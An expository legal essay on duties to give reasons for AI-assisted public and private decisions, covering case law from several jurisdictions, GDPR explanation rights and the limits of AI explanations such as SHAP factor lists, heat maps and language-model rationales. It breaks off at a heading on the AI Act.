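# Duties to Give Reasons for AI-Assisted Decisions, and Whether AI Explanations Warrant Trust

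## What a duty to give reasons is for, and what an AI explanation is

A duty to give reasons is a legal obligation on a decision-maker to state the grounds of a decision to the person affected or to a reviewing body. Courts and public authorities often owe such a duty, and doctors and insurers owe related ones. The law developed these duties for human decision-makers, who increasingly work with artificial intelligence (AI). Many AI systems supply an AI explanation, meaning any output that someone offers as an account of why the system gave a result, such as a heat map, a list of weighted factors or a written rationale. An AI explanation can look like a statement of reasons, and a hurried official may paste it into the decision letter. Whether it can serve the same purpose depends on what reasons are for and on what the explanation contains.

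### Two cases

The following two cases are invented. A woman with a chronic lung disease applies for a disability benefit, which the statute grants to anyone who cannot reliably walk 50 metres unaided. An AI system processes her application form, medical records and work history and scores the claim 31 out of 100, below the 40 needed for an award. It also lists factors for the score, with the absence of any hospital admission in the past year at the top. A caseworker adopts the result and refuses the benefit.

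In a hospital, an AI system classifies a shadow on a man's chest scan as cancer, at 80% confidence, and overlays a heat map that is brightest around the shadow. His doctor would have called the shadow an old scar. She has to decide whether to recommend a biopsy (taking a piece of tissue for testing) and give him her reasons. His insurer has to decide whether to pay.

### What reasons are for

One purpose of giving reasons is to improve the thinking of the person who writes them. In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada observed that drafting reasons leads administrators to examine their own thinking more carefully. The English judge Stephen Sedley had likewise said in *Regina v Universities Funding Council ex parte Institute of Dental Surgery* (1993) that giving reasons may "concentrate the decision-maker's mind on the right questions". Lawyers have mostly assumed this psychological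 claim. Katz and Zamir (2025) write in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* that people expect written reasons to foster more deliberate thinking. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, cite research in which having to explain a decision had both good and bad effects on the choice.

The effect, however strong, depends on the decision-maker not having decided yet. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) bases its main objection on this point. A prediction algorithm does not slow down or worry about its reputation because someone will later attach an explanation to its output. The objection is weaker where a human still decides, as in both cases above, but only if that human drafts the reasons, because a caseworker who copies out a list of factors skips the work that was meant to make her more careful.

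Reasons also let the person affected understand the decision and challenge it. In *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies* (quoted in 33 Bedford Row's *Court / Tribunal duty to give adequate reasons for decision (Collatory Case)*), the English Court of Appeal said that without reasons a losing party cannot know whether the court misdirected itself, and so whether there is anything to appeal. If the caseworker had written "you walk to the shop, which is 200 metres away", the claimant could reply that she stops four times on the way. Reasons also have a value that does not depend on winning. Kochan (2026), in *The Declaration of Independence as Kindling the American Culture of Reason-Giving*, quotes the administrative lawyer Jerry Mashaw's view that authority exercised without reasons treats a person as "a mere object of the law or political power".

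Reasons also allow a court to review how a decision was reached as well as its outcome. In *Vavilov*, the Supreme Court of Canada held that where the law requires reasons, the decision-maker must use them to justify the decision to the people it binds, and it is not enough that the decision could be justified. The court cited its earlier ruling in *Delta Air Lines v. Lukács*, where it set a decision aside because the chain of analysis was unreasonable, even though the outcome may have been reasonable.

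The remaining function of giving reasons concerns future cases. Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, set it out in the article *Giving Reasons* (1995) and restated it in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009). Schauer argues that a reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports. A doctor who prescribes a statin because the patient has high cholesterol implies that high cholesterol is a reason to prescribe statins to other patients too, though other considerations may outweigh it. Someone who gives a reason therefore announces something like a rule and is presumptively committed to following it in later cases. Schauer compares this to promising, because it is wrong to lead others to rely on what you said and then go back on it.

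Courts sometimes back out of the commitment they make by giving a reason. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court refused to let state courts enforce racial restrictions on the sale of land, reasoning that enforcement by a court turns private discrimination into action by the state. That reason also covers wills and trespass claims with a racial motive, but the Court was unwilling to follow it in those cases. When this happens, critics call the decision unprincipled, which they can do only because the Court had stated a reason. A broad reason also commits an institution in cases it cannot yet foresee, which is one explanation for why courts sometimes prefer to give narrow reasons or none.

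If the authority in the refused benefit case writes "we refuse because you had no hospital admission", it commits itself to counting the lack of an admission against every claimant, and the next claimant's lawyer can ask whether it does. Writing that the lack of an admission lowered this score by 14 points commits it to very little, because the same factor may move another claimant's score by three points, and retraining the system may change both figures. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that such an explanation can serve neither as a rule nor as guidance.

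### Three questions that "why?" can ask

A claimant who asks why she lost may want to know what caused the system's output. Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, address this question. They define an explanation as a description of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion, in terms a human can follow. They want it to answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently.

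She may instead want to know what justifies the decision. A justification is a consideration that supports the decision's correctness or lawfulness, whether or not it caused the decision. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) quotes a survey of AI research that draws the same distinction, saying that a justification explains why a decision is good, and may or may not do so by explaining how it was made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) draws a similar distinction for human action between normative reasons, which favour an action, and motivating reasons, for which someone acts.

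Or she may be asking why anyone should believe the system is right. The answer is a record of how often the system has been right about claims like hers.

The benefit case shows how different the answers can be. Suppose the missing hospital admission did most to lower the score. That identifies the main cause of the low score but does not justify the refusal, because the statutory test concerns walking, and a person can be badly breathless for years without being admitted to hospital. Now suppose the file also holds a physiotherapist's report that the claimant walks 300 metres on most days without stopping. The report would help to justify the refusal even if the system never processed it. Finally, suppose a panel of specialists has agreed with the system on 92 of every 100 comparable claims. That is a good reason to expect the refusal to be correct, but it identifies neither the factors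 that moved her score nor the fact about her that fails the statutory test. It also leaves her nothing to dispute except whether her claim is one of the eight in every 100 on which the panel would disagree with the system.

The law is concerned with what caused a decision, even though human decision-makers may also run these questions together. Schauer describes the view of the Legal Realists, a school of mainly American jurists, that judges often sense the right outcome first and then look for law to support it, so the published opinion justifies the outcome but does not record how the judge reached it. He thinks there is a good deal of truth in this. On that view, it would be odd to expect a machine to be more candid than a court, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend holding AI systems, for now, to a similar standard of explanation to the one people face. But in *Vavilov* the Supreme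 Court of Canada also held that an otherwise reasonable outcome cannot stand if the decision-maker reached it on an improper basis. For example, a physiotherapist's report found in the file afterwards does not cure a refusal that was really based on the claimant's nationality.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) divides explanations more finely, into factual (which inputs and procedures influenced the outcome), normative (why the standards are just), actionable (how to correct or review the outcome) and institutional (who approved it and who supervises). Supplying one kind does not automatically supply the others, and the paper adds that a factor's contribution to an output is not by itself a legal justification. None of the four is evidence that the system is usually right, so reliability has to be assessed separately.

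### The main kinds of AI explanation

The kind of AI explanation an official is most likely to see is a list of weighted factors, and two common methods of producing one are LIME and SHAP. LIME varies the inputs slightly, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula that imitates the system for cases close to the one being explained. SHAP takes the difference between the case's output and the average output and divides it among the inputs. If the average claim scores 55 and this one scores 31, SHAP might account for the 24-point difference by subtracting 14 points for no hospital admission, 9 for a part-time job and 5 for few prescriptions, and adding 4 for age. The figures add up exactly, which makes the list look complete, but that does not make it complete as a matter of law.

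A heat map, or saliency map, does something similar for images by colouring the regions that most influenced the output. It shows the doctor which region mattered, but not whether the ragged edge of the shadow or its density made the difference, and she would want to discuss the ragged edge with a colleague. The difficulty is greater for patients, and Wasserman Rozen and colleagues doubt that an ordinary person would get much from a saliency map.

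Some systems retrieve similar past cases, such as the ten earlier scans closest to the current one, along with their eventual diagnoses. This will appeal to lawyers because it resembles arguing from precedent. The resemblance is partial, since similarity depends on the system's own measure, and two benefit claims may count as similar on grounds that no tribunal would accept.

A counterfactual states a change to the inputs that would have changed the result, as in "had your income been higher, we would have approved the loan". It can be far more useful than a list of important features. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) gives the example of a rejected applicant who receives the 100 most important features when an extra $200 of income would have been enough. But an accurate counterfactual can still fail to give a reason for the decision. A claimant who reads "Had you spent one night in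 hospital, your score would have been 43" learns how to win, but the statement also suggests that the system is measuring the wrong thing.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also write explanations. A written rationale is prose that supports the result, and it looks more like a judgment or a decision letter than other forms of explanation do. A chain of thought is the step-by-step text a language model writes before its answer. People tend to treat it as a transcript of the reasoning, though it may leave out or misdescribe what produced the answer.

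A post-hoc explanation is one that a separate method or model, such as LIME or SHAP, generates after the output. A faithful explanation correctly describes what produced the output. A post-hoc explanation can be faithful, and a chain of thought can be unfaithful even though it comes before the answer. Researchers have devised tests of faithfulness, which are needed because an explanation can seem sensible without being faithful.

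### Reliability, reliance and the step from explanation to trust

Reliability is how often a system is right on cases of the kind at hand. Calibration is how closely its stated confidence matches its observed accuracy. If the hospital's system is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 scans it labels as cancer at 80% confidence will show cancer. A system can have either quality without the other. For example, a system that always reports 55% confidence and is right 55% of the time is perfectly calibrated but too unreliable to be much use.

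Over-reliance means following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. Appropriate reliance avoids both. Suppose a doctor follows the system on 70 of those 100 scans but cannot tell its correct readings from its wrong ones. She follows 56 correct readings and 14 wrong ones, and she rejects 24 correct readings. If a heat map then makes her more confident in every reading, so that she follows 90, under-reliance falls from 24 cases to 8 and over-reliance rises from 14 to 18. She makes fewer mistakes overall, but only because the system was right on most of the scans. Had it been right on half of them, the heat map would have added ten errors and removed ten. The heat map never helped her pick out a wrong reading. To do that, it would have to track reliability, which means being more likely to appear, or to look strong, when the AI is right than when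 it is wrong.

Much of the interest in AI explanations rests on the inference that a system can be trusted because it explained itself, which skips this condition. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) finds that the research literature shares an assumption that explanation comes before trust and makes it possible. The law of reasons encourages the same inference because, as Kochan notes, people use the reasons they receive to judge whether reliance is warranted. Between humans this is often sensible. A caseworker who cannot say why she refused a claim has probably not thought about it, and if she invents a reason, she will be held to it in the next case. A language model can produce a fluent rationale for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found GPT-4 remarkably good at giving coherent explanations even when its output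 was wrong or nonsensical.

Bigdeli et al. (2025) write in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that explainability does not imply trustworthiness, even in the best case. They also repeat a more hopeful proposal, that explanation could lead to trustworthy AI if the user grasps the model's true reasoning process and that process matches reasoning the user already finds agreeable. The second condition is the weak point, because a match with the user's reasoning does not show that the model's conclusion is correct. For example, the doctor already believes that a shadow on the lung is the place to look for cancer, so a heat map that highlights the shadow agrees with her. But the map may highlight the shadow just as brightly on the 20 scans where it is a scar.

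## Establishing what reasons a public authority owes

Suppose the claimant with chronic lung disease wants to challenge the refusal of her benefit. Her lawyer has to find out whether the authority owed her reasons, what they had to contain, when they had to exist, and what she gains if they were inadequate. The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Canada differ much more on whether there is a duty than on the other questions. Judges worked out nearly all of these rules with human officials in mind.

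### Whether the authority owes reasons

A US federal agency that denies a written application must give prompt notice with "a brief statement of the grounds for denial" under 5 U.S.C. § 555(e), part of the Administrative Procedure Act. The only exceptions are for self-explanatory denials and those that affirm an earlier one. In formal proceedings, § 557(c) requires the agency to record its findings and conclusions, with reasons, on every material issue of fact, law or discretion. Both sections are published on GovInfo, the federal government's publishing site. A federal caseworker who refused a benefit would owe the claimant at least the brief statement. State agencies must follow their own states' statutes and the federal Constitution.

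The leading constitutional case on benefits is the US Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City stopped welfare payments after sending recipients a letter with its reasons and giving them seven days to request a review on paper. Recipients could not appear in person or question witnesses. The Court held that the city had to offer a hearing before payments stopped, because a person who wrongly loses them may have nothing to live on while she waits. The deciding official need not write a full opinion but should state the reasons and indicate the evidence relied on.

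*Goldberg* may not help this claimant, who is applying for the first time. Many lower courts have held that the Constitution protects an applicant's interest in a benefit, as it does a current recipient's, but the Supreme Court never has. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court also let the government stop disability payments before a hearing, partly because the recipient could already read the agency's reasons and answer them in writing.

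*AI and Public Law* (2025), a lecture Sales gave as a justice of the UK Supreme Court, explains that the UK has no general duty to give reasons. Parliament can impose a duty by statute, and judges usually imply one where a decision resembles a court's or where fairness requires it. In *Doody* (1993), the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary had to show "how his mind is working" when he set the minimum time that certain murderers would spend in prison. In the Institute of Dental Surgery case of the same year, the court held that a funding body owed no reasons for a research rating, which it regarded as a matter of academic judgement. Although a score of 31 looks rather like a research rating, the refusal is closer to *Doody* because it depends on a statutory test and affects someone's income. UK social security regulations let claimants ask for written reasons regardless.

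In EU law the duty is general. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based, and Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights makes reasons part of a right to good administration. Article 41 binds the EU's own institutions, however, so a national disability benefit will usually fall outside it. (Data-protection law and the EU's AI Act add separate rights for people subject to some automated decisions.)

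Canadian courts consider what is at stake when deciding whether a public authority owes reasons. In *Baker v. Canada* (1999), Mavis Baker, a Jamaican woman with four Canadian-born children, asked to stay in Canada on humanitarian grounds. The Supreme Court held that fairness required written reasons for a decision so important to her. The refused claimant could make a similar argument.

### What the reasons must contain

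*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) sets the American standard. The US road safety agency had required carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seatbelts, but withdrew the rule because most carmakers planned to use belts that drivers could easily detach. The Supreme Court set the withdrawal aside because the agency had not explained why it did not simply require airbags. An agency must show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made, and must not ignore an important part of the problem or rely on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.

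Under that standard, an authority that refuses the benefit because the claimant had no hospital admission has to explain how admissions relate to walking. People who cannot walk 50 metres probably do end up in hospital more often, but the authority would still have to explain why it preferred this indirect evidence to direct evidence of how far the claimant walks.

The UK test for adequate reasons comes from *South Bucks District Council v. Porter* (2004). A planning inspector had allowed a Gypsy woman in poor health to keep her mobile home on protected land, and the council complained that his reasons were inadequate. The House of Lords disagreed, holding that reasons can be short but must be intelligible and show how the decision-maker resolved the main disputed issues. In the benefit case, the main issue is whether the claimant can *reliably* walk 50 metres. A letter that never mentions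 reliability would not show how the decision-maker resolved that issue, however many weighted factors it listed.

The EU's Court of Justice has a similar requirement. An institution must disclose its reasoning clearly enough for the person affected to understand it and for a court to review it, though it need not discuss every fact. In *Vavilov*, the Supreme Court of Canada added that reasons must respond to the central arguments and reflect the stakes for the individual. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies, and an official cancelled his citizenship under an exception for children of foreign governments' employees. The court ruled against the official because she had not addressed strong arguments that the exception covered only children of people with diplomatic immunity.

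A letter reading only "Your score was 31 and an award requires 40" would probably fail in all four systems, because it applies a threshold that is not in the statute and answers none of the claimant's points. A letter would have a much better chance if it accepted that she has lung disease, cited the physiotherapist's record that she walks 300 metres on most days, and explained why that outweighs her own account of stopping four times on the way to the shop. A language model can write such a letter in a few seconds, whether or not anyone decided the claim on that basis.

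### When the reasons must exist

American courts review the reasons an agency acted on, and do not accept better ones that its lawyers think of later. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the US securities markets, had stopped a company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought while the company was reorganising. It relied on earlier court decisions about managers' duties. The Supreme Court found that those decisions did not support the order. It also refused to uphold the order on the basis of the Commission's expertise, because the Commission had not relied on that expertise at the time. The Commission then made the same decision again, this time relying on its expertise, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

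In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the agency gave its reason when it made the decision, but the Court did not believe it. The Secretary of Commerce said he was adding a citizenship question to the 2020 census because the Department of Justice needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question from early in his tenure and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. The Court called the stated reason contrived and sent the decision back, even though it accepted that the evidence before him could support a citizenship question. It also said that an official may have other motives alongside the stated reason, and that courts look behind the official record only on a strong showing of bad faith.

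These two cases matter for AI explanations. Suppose the caseworker refuses the claim because the score is below 40, and then has a language model write a letter based on a physiotherapist's report she has never opened. Even if everything in the letter is true, the refusal is still open to challenge, because she did not rely on the report.

English courts similarly resist reasons that officials add later, Sales said, particularly when no record from the time supports them, because even an honest official tends to rationalise a decision once someone has challenged it. Where an authority gave no reasons at the time, courts have sometimes accepted a later explanation. He suggested that they could be readier to do so for automated systems, which often cannot give reasons immediately without losing speed. That is a fair point about a system that produces only a number, but it has little force for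 language models, which write quickly and whose letters may be untrue however long the authority takes to send them.

The EU rule is stricter on timing. In *Michel v. Parliament* (1981), the Court of Justice held that a person should in principle receive the reasons together with the decision, and that an institution cannot make up for missing reasons by giving them later in court.

### What happens when the reasons fail

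A claimant who wins usually gets a fresh decision, but the authority may reject her again and give better reasons, as happened to the managers in *Chenery*. In England she may not get a fresh decision at all. Under *Porter* she must show that the poor reasons substantially prejudiced her, and since 2015 a statute has generally required judges to refuse a remedy when the outcome would very likely have been much the same anyway. If the physiotherapist's report is sound, the authority will rely on that statute.

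Three rulings from 2026 on invented legal authorities show how much depends on the part that the defective passage played in the decision:

- In *Horvath v. Canada*, as Mach reports in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* (2026), a refugee board had quoted a court ruling that does not exist on the pivotal question of whether harassment is a serious crime. The judge found this and other errors and sent the case back. Nobody showed that the board had used AI, and the man's own lawyer doubts it.
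- In *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*, an English prosecutor's record of her decision to continue prosecuting a boy cited a non-existent case three times. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), the judges called her explanation unsatisfactory but held that it made no difference to his challenge. The Guardian newspaper understood that the citation came from an AI summary in an internet search, though the judgment does not mention AI.
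- The Gujarat High Court in India quashed a tax officer's order that relied exclusively on AI-generated judgments, as LiveLaw reports in *AI-Generated Case Laws In Tax Order* (2026).

The English prosecution survived because the judges thought the decision could stand without the invented case, whereas the tax order had nothing else to support it.

### Whether a language model's text can be the authority's reasons

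Officials have long signed letters that someone else drafted. The law allows this, but an authority that adopts another's text also takes on its faults. In *Baker*, the official who made the decision had written no reasons, so the Supreme Court of Canada treated a junior officer's notes as the reasons. The notes were full of hostile remarks about Baker's mental illness and the number of her children, and the Court set the decision aside for apparent bias.

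By analogy, a language model's text can be the authority's reasons if the official actually decides on the grounds it states. A caseworker might read the file, conclude that the claimant can walk 50 metres, and use a model to put her conclusion into clear prose. Or the model might generate a rationale, which she checks against the physiotherapist's report and finds convincing. That rationale is then her ground for refusing, even if it misdescribes the computation that produced the model's recommendation. The text is not her reason if she refused because of the score, or because the system is usually right, and the model then produced a rationale about walking.

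Proof is difficult because the finished letter may read the same in every case. In *Department of Commerce*, emails and other internal documents showed the real sequence of events. A claimant would need similar evidence, such as a log showing that the caseworker entered the refusal before anyone opened the report. Without it, a court will normally accept the reasons given in the letter.

Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, defends the more demanding view that the official must do the thinking herself. His example is Nevada, which planned to have a Google system draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals from the hearing transcripts and evidence. A human referee would review each draft, then sign or revise it. The state hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. Pasquale fears that referees will sign any draft that seems plausible, and the courts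 may be unable to correct their mistakes, because a Nevada court cannot substitute its own judgement for the referee's.

Pasquale rejects the comparison between a language model and a law clerk on two grounds. The first is that a model only predicts the next word and has no experience of the hardship that a refusal causes. This is the weaker argument, because a clerk without that experience can still write a sound draft, and how a model produces text does not determine whether the text is right. The second ground is legal and does not depend on what models can do. In the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, a statute required a minister to consider representations about a site sacred to Aboriginal women, and he read only a summary. The judges held that he had to consider the representations himself and could not rely on someone else's assessment of their worth. That reasoning would apply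 even to a perfect summary.

How much reading this requires is unclear. Pasquale accepts that a minister need not read every page of a 700-page file if he considers the core arguments. The file is from *Carrascalao* (2017), where the Federal Court of Australia found that the minister had at most 43 minutes for two cases and had not properly considered either. A Nevada referee with five minutes might face the same objection, though benefit appeals are usually shorter. The doctrine also depends on the wording of each statute. Pasquale notes that US law emphasizes explanation while Australian law emphasizes consideration, so an American claimant may find it harder to complain that nobody thought about her case.

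### The courts' own duty

Judges also owe reasons, and in Europe this duty is part of the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Judges need not answer every argument, but they must deal with any that could decide the case. In *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), a bar owner facing eviction argued that his landlady had sued too late. The Spanish appeal court ruled against him without mentioning the point, and the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. The test is fairly formal, because the European Court checks whether the national court gave an answer and seldom whether the answer was correct.

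In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the best-known case of a judge using an algorithm, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a six-year prison sentence for Eric Loomis, whom a commercial tool called COMPAS had rated a high risk for reoffending. COMPAS's developer kept the method secret, and Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of a score he could not examine. The court upheld the sentence because he could check the information that went into the tool and the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It added that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that judges who use one must state the factors that independently support the sentence.

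This protects the defendant only if the independent factors actually determined the sentence. A judge who is unsure, sees "high risk" and settles on six years can still cite the seriousness of the offence and the criminal record, which were already in the file. That kind of influence cannot easily be detected from the stated reasons. Some legal scholars therefore want judges to disclose whether they used AI, at which stage, and how much of its output went into the judgment. Disclosure would at least give the losing party something to question. Courts have so far preferred to restrict the use of AI. Quebec's courts issued guidelines in September 2026 that require the reasoning to stay with the judge, according to the headline of Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning*. A Johannesburg judge took a similar position that month in a separate opinion described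 in Polity's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Judicial decision-making* (2026).

### Whether the standards for humans are enough

One view is that AI-assisted decisions require no new law on giving reasons. It draws on a comparison of Denmark, Germany, France and the UK, where an authority that owes reasons must connect the facts of the case to the legal rule. If a Danish municipality refuses to compensate a parent for staying at home with a sick child, it has to explain why the illness does not count as serious under the statute. It does not have to describe what happened in the caseworker's brain, so on this view it should not have to describe an algorithm's weights either. The authority remains fully responsible for the decision, and the parent can question it in ordinary language.

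Supporters of this view have suggested a check modelled on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A human and an AI system each draft a decision on the same case, and a senior official finalises the more convincing draft without knowing which one the AI wrote. They also propose giving a random share of cases to humans alone, so that the system keeps learning from new human decisions and does not lock in past practice.

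The argument is right about the decision letter. The claimant needs to know why the authority thinks she can walk 50 metres, and she could not learn that from a neural network's weights. But the comparison with neurons does not address the harder question of whether the stated grounds were the real ones. Danish law requires an explanation to be truthful. A court can ask an official whether nationality influenced her, and disbelieve a denial if her emails suggest otherwise. If an AI score influenced her, someone has to find out what influenced the score. The blind comparison of drafts does not help, because it favours the more convincing draft, which may not be the correct one.

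Scale is another problem. A caseworker who gives too much weight to hospital admissions affects only the claims she handles, while a system with the same fault affects every claim in the country, even though each decision letter may look reasonable by itself. Sales pointed out that judicial review in England deals mainly with individual cases and has no formal procedure for examining a group of claims processed by the same algorithm. He suggested that once there are signs of a systemic fault, the authority should have to explain how its system works and what results it produces. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, an article on EU law written while the AI Act was still a draft, concludes that the duty to give reasons is a useful starting point but leaves several matters unclear, and that neither data-protection law nor the draft Act filled the gaps.

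France already requires more of some algorithmic decisions than of human ones. In 2018 its Constitutional Council, which reviews legislation, upheld a law that allowed authorities to make some individual decisions by algorithm alone, on conditions. The authority must tell the person it used an algorithm, a human must be able to reconsider the decision, and the authority must understand the system well enough to explain in detail how it handled the case. The Council concluded that an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. A system that learns from data and then stays fixed until someone approves an update could still qualify. The ruling would not cover the benefit case if the caseworker really decides. Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*,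 note that the many French and European texts on explaining algorithms do not always mean the same thing by "explanation".

### How often the method is right

The duties described so far concern whether the grounds are relevant to the statute, whether they rationally support the result, and whether the authority honestly relied on them. They seldom concern how often the method gets the right answer. The EU's Court of Justice treats the adequacy of reasons as separate from their correctness, and English judges reviewing a decision do not normally consider its merits. An authority could therefore give legally adequate reasons even if its system misjudged one claim in five.

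The school district in Houston, Texas, used a private company's software to rate teachers by their pupils' progress on tests, and could dismiss those with low ratings. The company kept the code secret even from the district. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. He rejected their claim that the method was too inaccurate to be rational, because the Constitution lets governments use imprecise methods. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

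Accuracy did matter in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016). Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and when many budgets fell, its notices did not explain why. A federal judge found the notices inadequate. The state had also discarded about two-thirds of the records it meant to build the formula on, because they were incomplete or unreliable, and had not properly tested the formula. The judge held that budgets set this way were arbitrary and denied participants due process.

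*Mathews v. Eldridge* helps reconcile the two cases because it requires US courts to weigh the risk that a procedure will produce wrong decisions. Error rates are relevant to that risk but can be hard to use. In *Mathews*, the parties offered reversal rates from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions they counted, and the Court doubted that statistics alone could show whether a procedure was fair. Reversal rates are also a poor measure of error because many people with a good claim never appeal.

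English law could address a system's accuracy in another way. Sales proposed that courts check whether an official has considered, among other things, the system's performance and accuracy in live use. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that the existing duty to make reasonable inquiries extends to a system's reliability. Under either approach, before relying on the system's score, the caseworker would need to know how often the specialists' panel agreed with the system.

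## Answering a statutory request to explain an automated decision

Data-protection law in the EU and the UK lets people ask private companies, as well as public authorities, why an automated decision went against them. They therefore do not always have to show that a public authority owed them reasons. Most of the litigation so far concerns credit scores.

### Who can ask under EU data-protection law

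Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to see the personal data an organisation holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions, Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences. The organisation normally has one month to answer and cannot charge a fee.

Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for a person or affect them to a similar degree. People have a right not to be subject to such a decision unless a contract with them requires it, legislation authorises it with suitable safeguards, or they have explicitly consented. If an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for health data.

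In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), the EU's Court of Justice, or CJEU (2023), largely prevented credit agencies from using the word "solely" to avoid the duty to explain by saying that they only calculate scores and that banks make the decisions. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but would not disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also pointed out that its customers made the actual decisions.

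The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with someone. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's view, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it had made no decision, and the bank could not have given one because lenders generally do not know how an agency calculates a score.

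The ruling also made the scoring unlawful unless an exception applies, because the CJEU treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. A national law that authorises automated decisions must require appropriate statistical procedures and measures to minimise errors. Whether an organisation may use the system therefore depends partly on its accuracy, though the person who asks for an explanation may never see the evidence for that accuracy.

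It is less clear how *SCHUFA* applies to the disability claimant whose benefit the authority refused. The judgment concerned a separate scoring company and stressed the gap in legal protection that could arise when three parties are involved, whereas her authority may both run the system and make the decision. Whether the decision counts as solely automated would then depend on whether the caseworker's involvement was real. Under guidelines from European data-protection authorities, a reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the result. A caseworker who agrees with the system 99 times in 100 may be approving its results without checking them, but a careful caseworker would also often agree with an accurate system. Here too, a log of what the caseworker opened and when would be better evidence.

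Breaking the prohibition can lead to large fines. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026) summarises a case that began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently closed accounts if the ratings stayed low. The Dutch data-protection authority found that these decisions were fully automated and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (August 2026), says the fine was the second-largest yet under the GDPR. Uber replied that its policies include human review. It has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

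### What a sufficient answer contains

The leading case on the content of an explanation is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked the agency to explain, it told her it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested her credit was very good.

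An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, decided that the agency had complied, although the agency had supplied nothing new. CK sued again, and the next court appointed an expert. The expert thought the agency should disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the other disclosures.

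The CJEU took a different approach, holding that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step does not meet that standard, because she could not be expected to follow either. The complexity of the system does not excuse the agency from explaining it. CK must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and, the court's press release adds, how it used them (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The national court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far different data would have changed the result. The agency also had to account for the difference between the good score it sent CK and the bad one it gave the phone operator.

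The court set this standard because the explanation is meant to let CK exercise her right to contest the decision, and she cannot do that effectively without understanding the reasons for it. A list of factors in technical language would therefore fail even if it were accurate.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. A bank cannot comply by asking a language model for a sensible account of why someone like the applicant might be a poor risk, unless that account describes what the scoring system did. The applicant can seldom tell whether it does. The Vienna court worried that a company could send false information without anyone noticing. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list, and it gave CK no general right to the material she would need to test the explanation herself. She can check that the agency's data about her are correct, but otherwise she largely depends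 on a regulator or a court, which will need technical tests of whether the explanation describes the system.

A company can no longer refuse an explanation simply by claiming secrecy. If it believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access that would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this. Eric Loomis had no comparable procedure in Wisconsin, where he could not examine the secret method behind his risk score.

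### Article 86 of the AI Act

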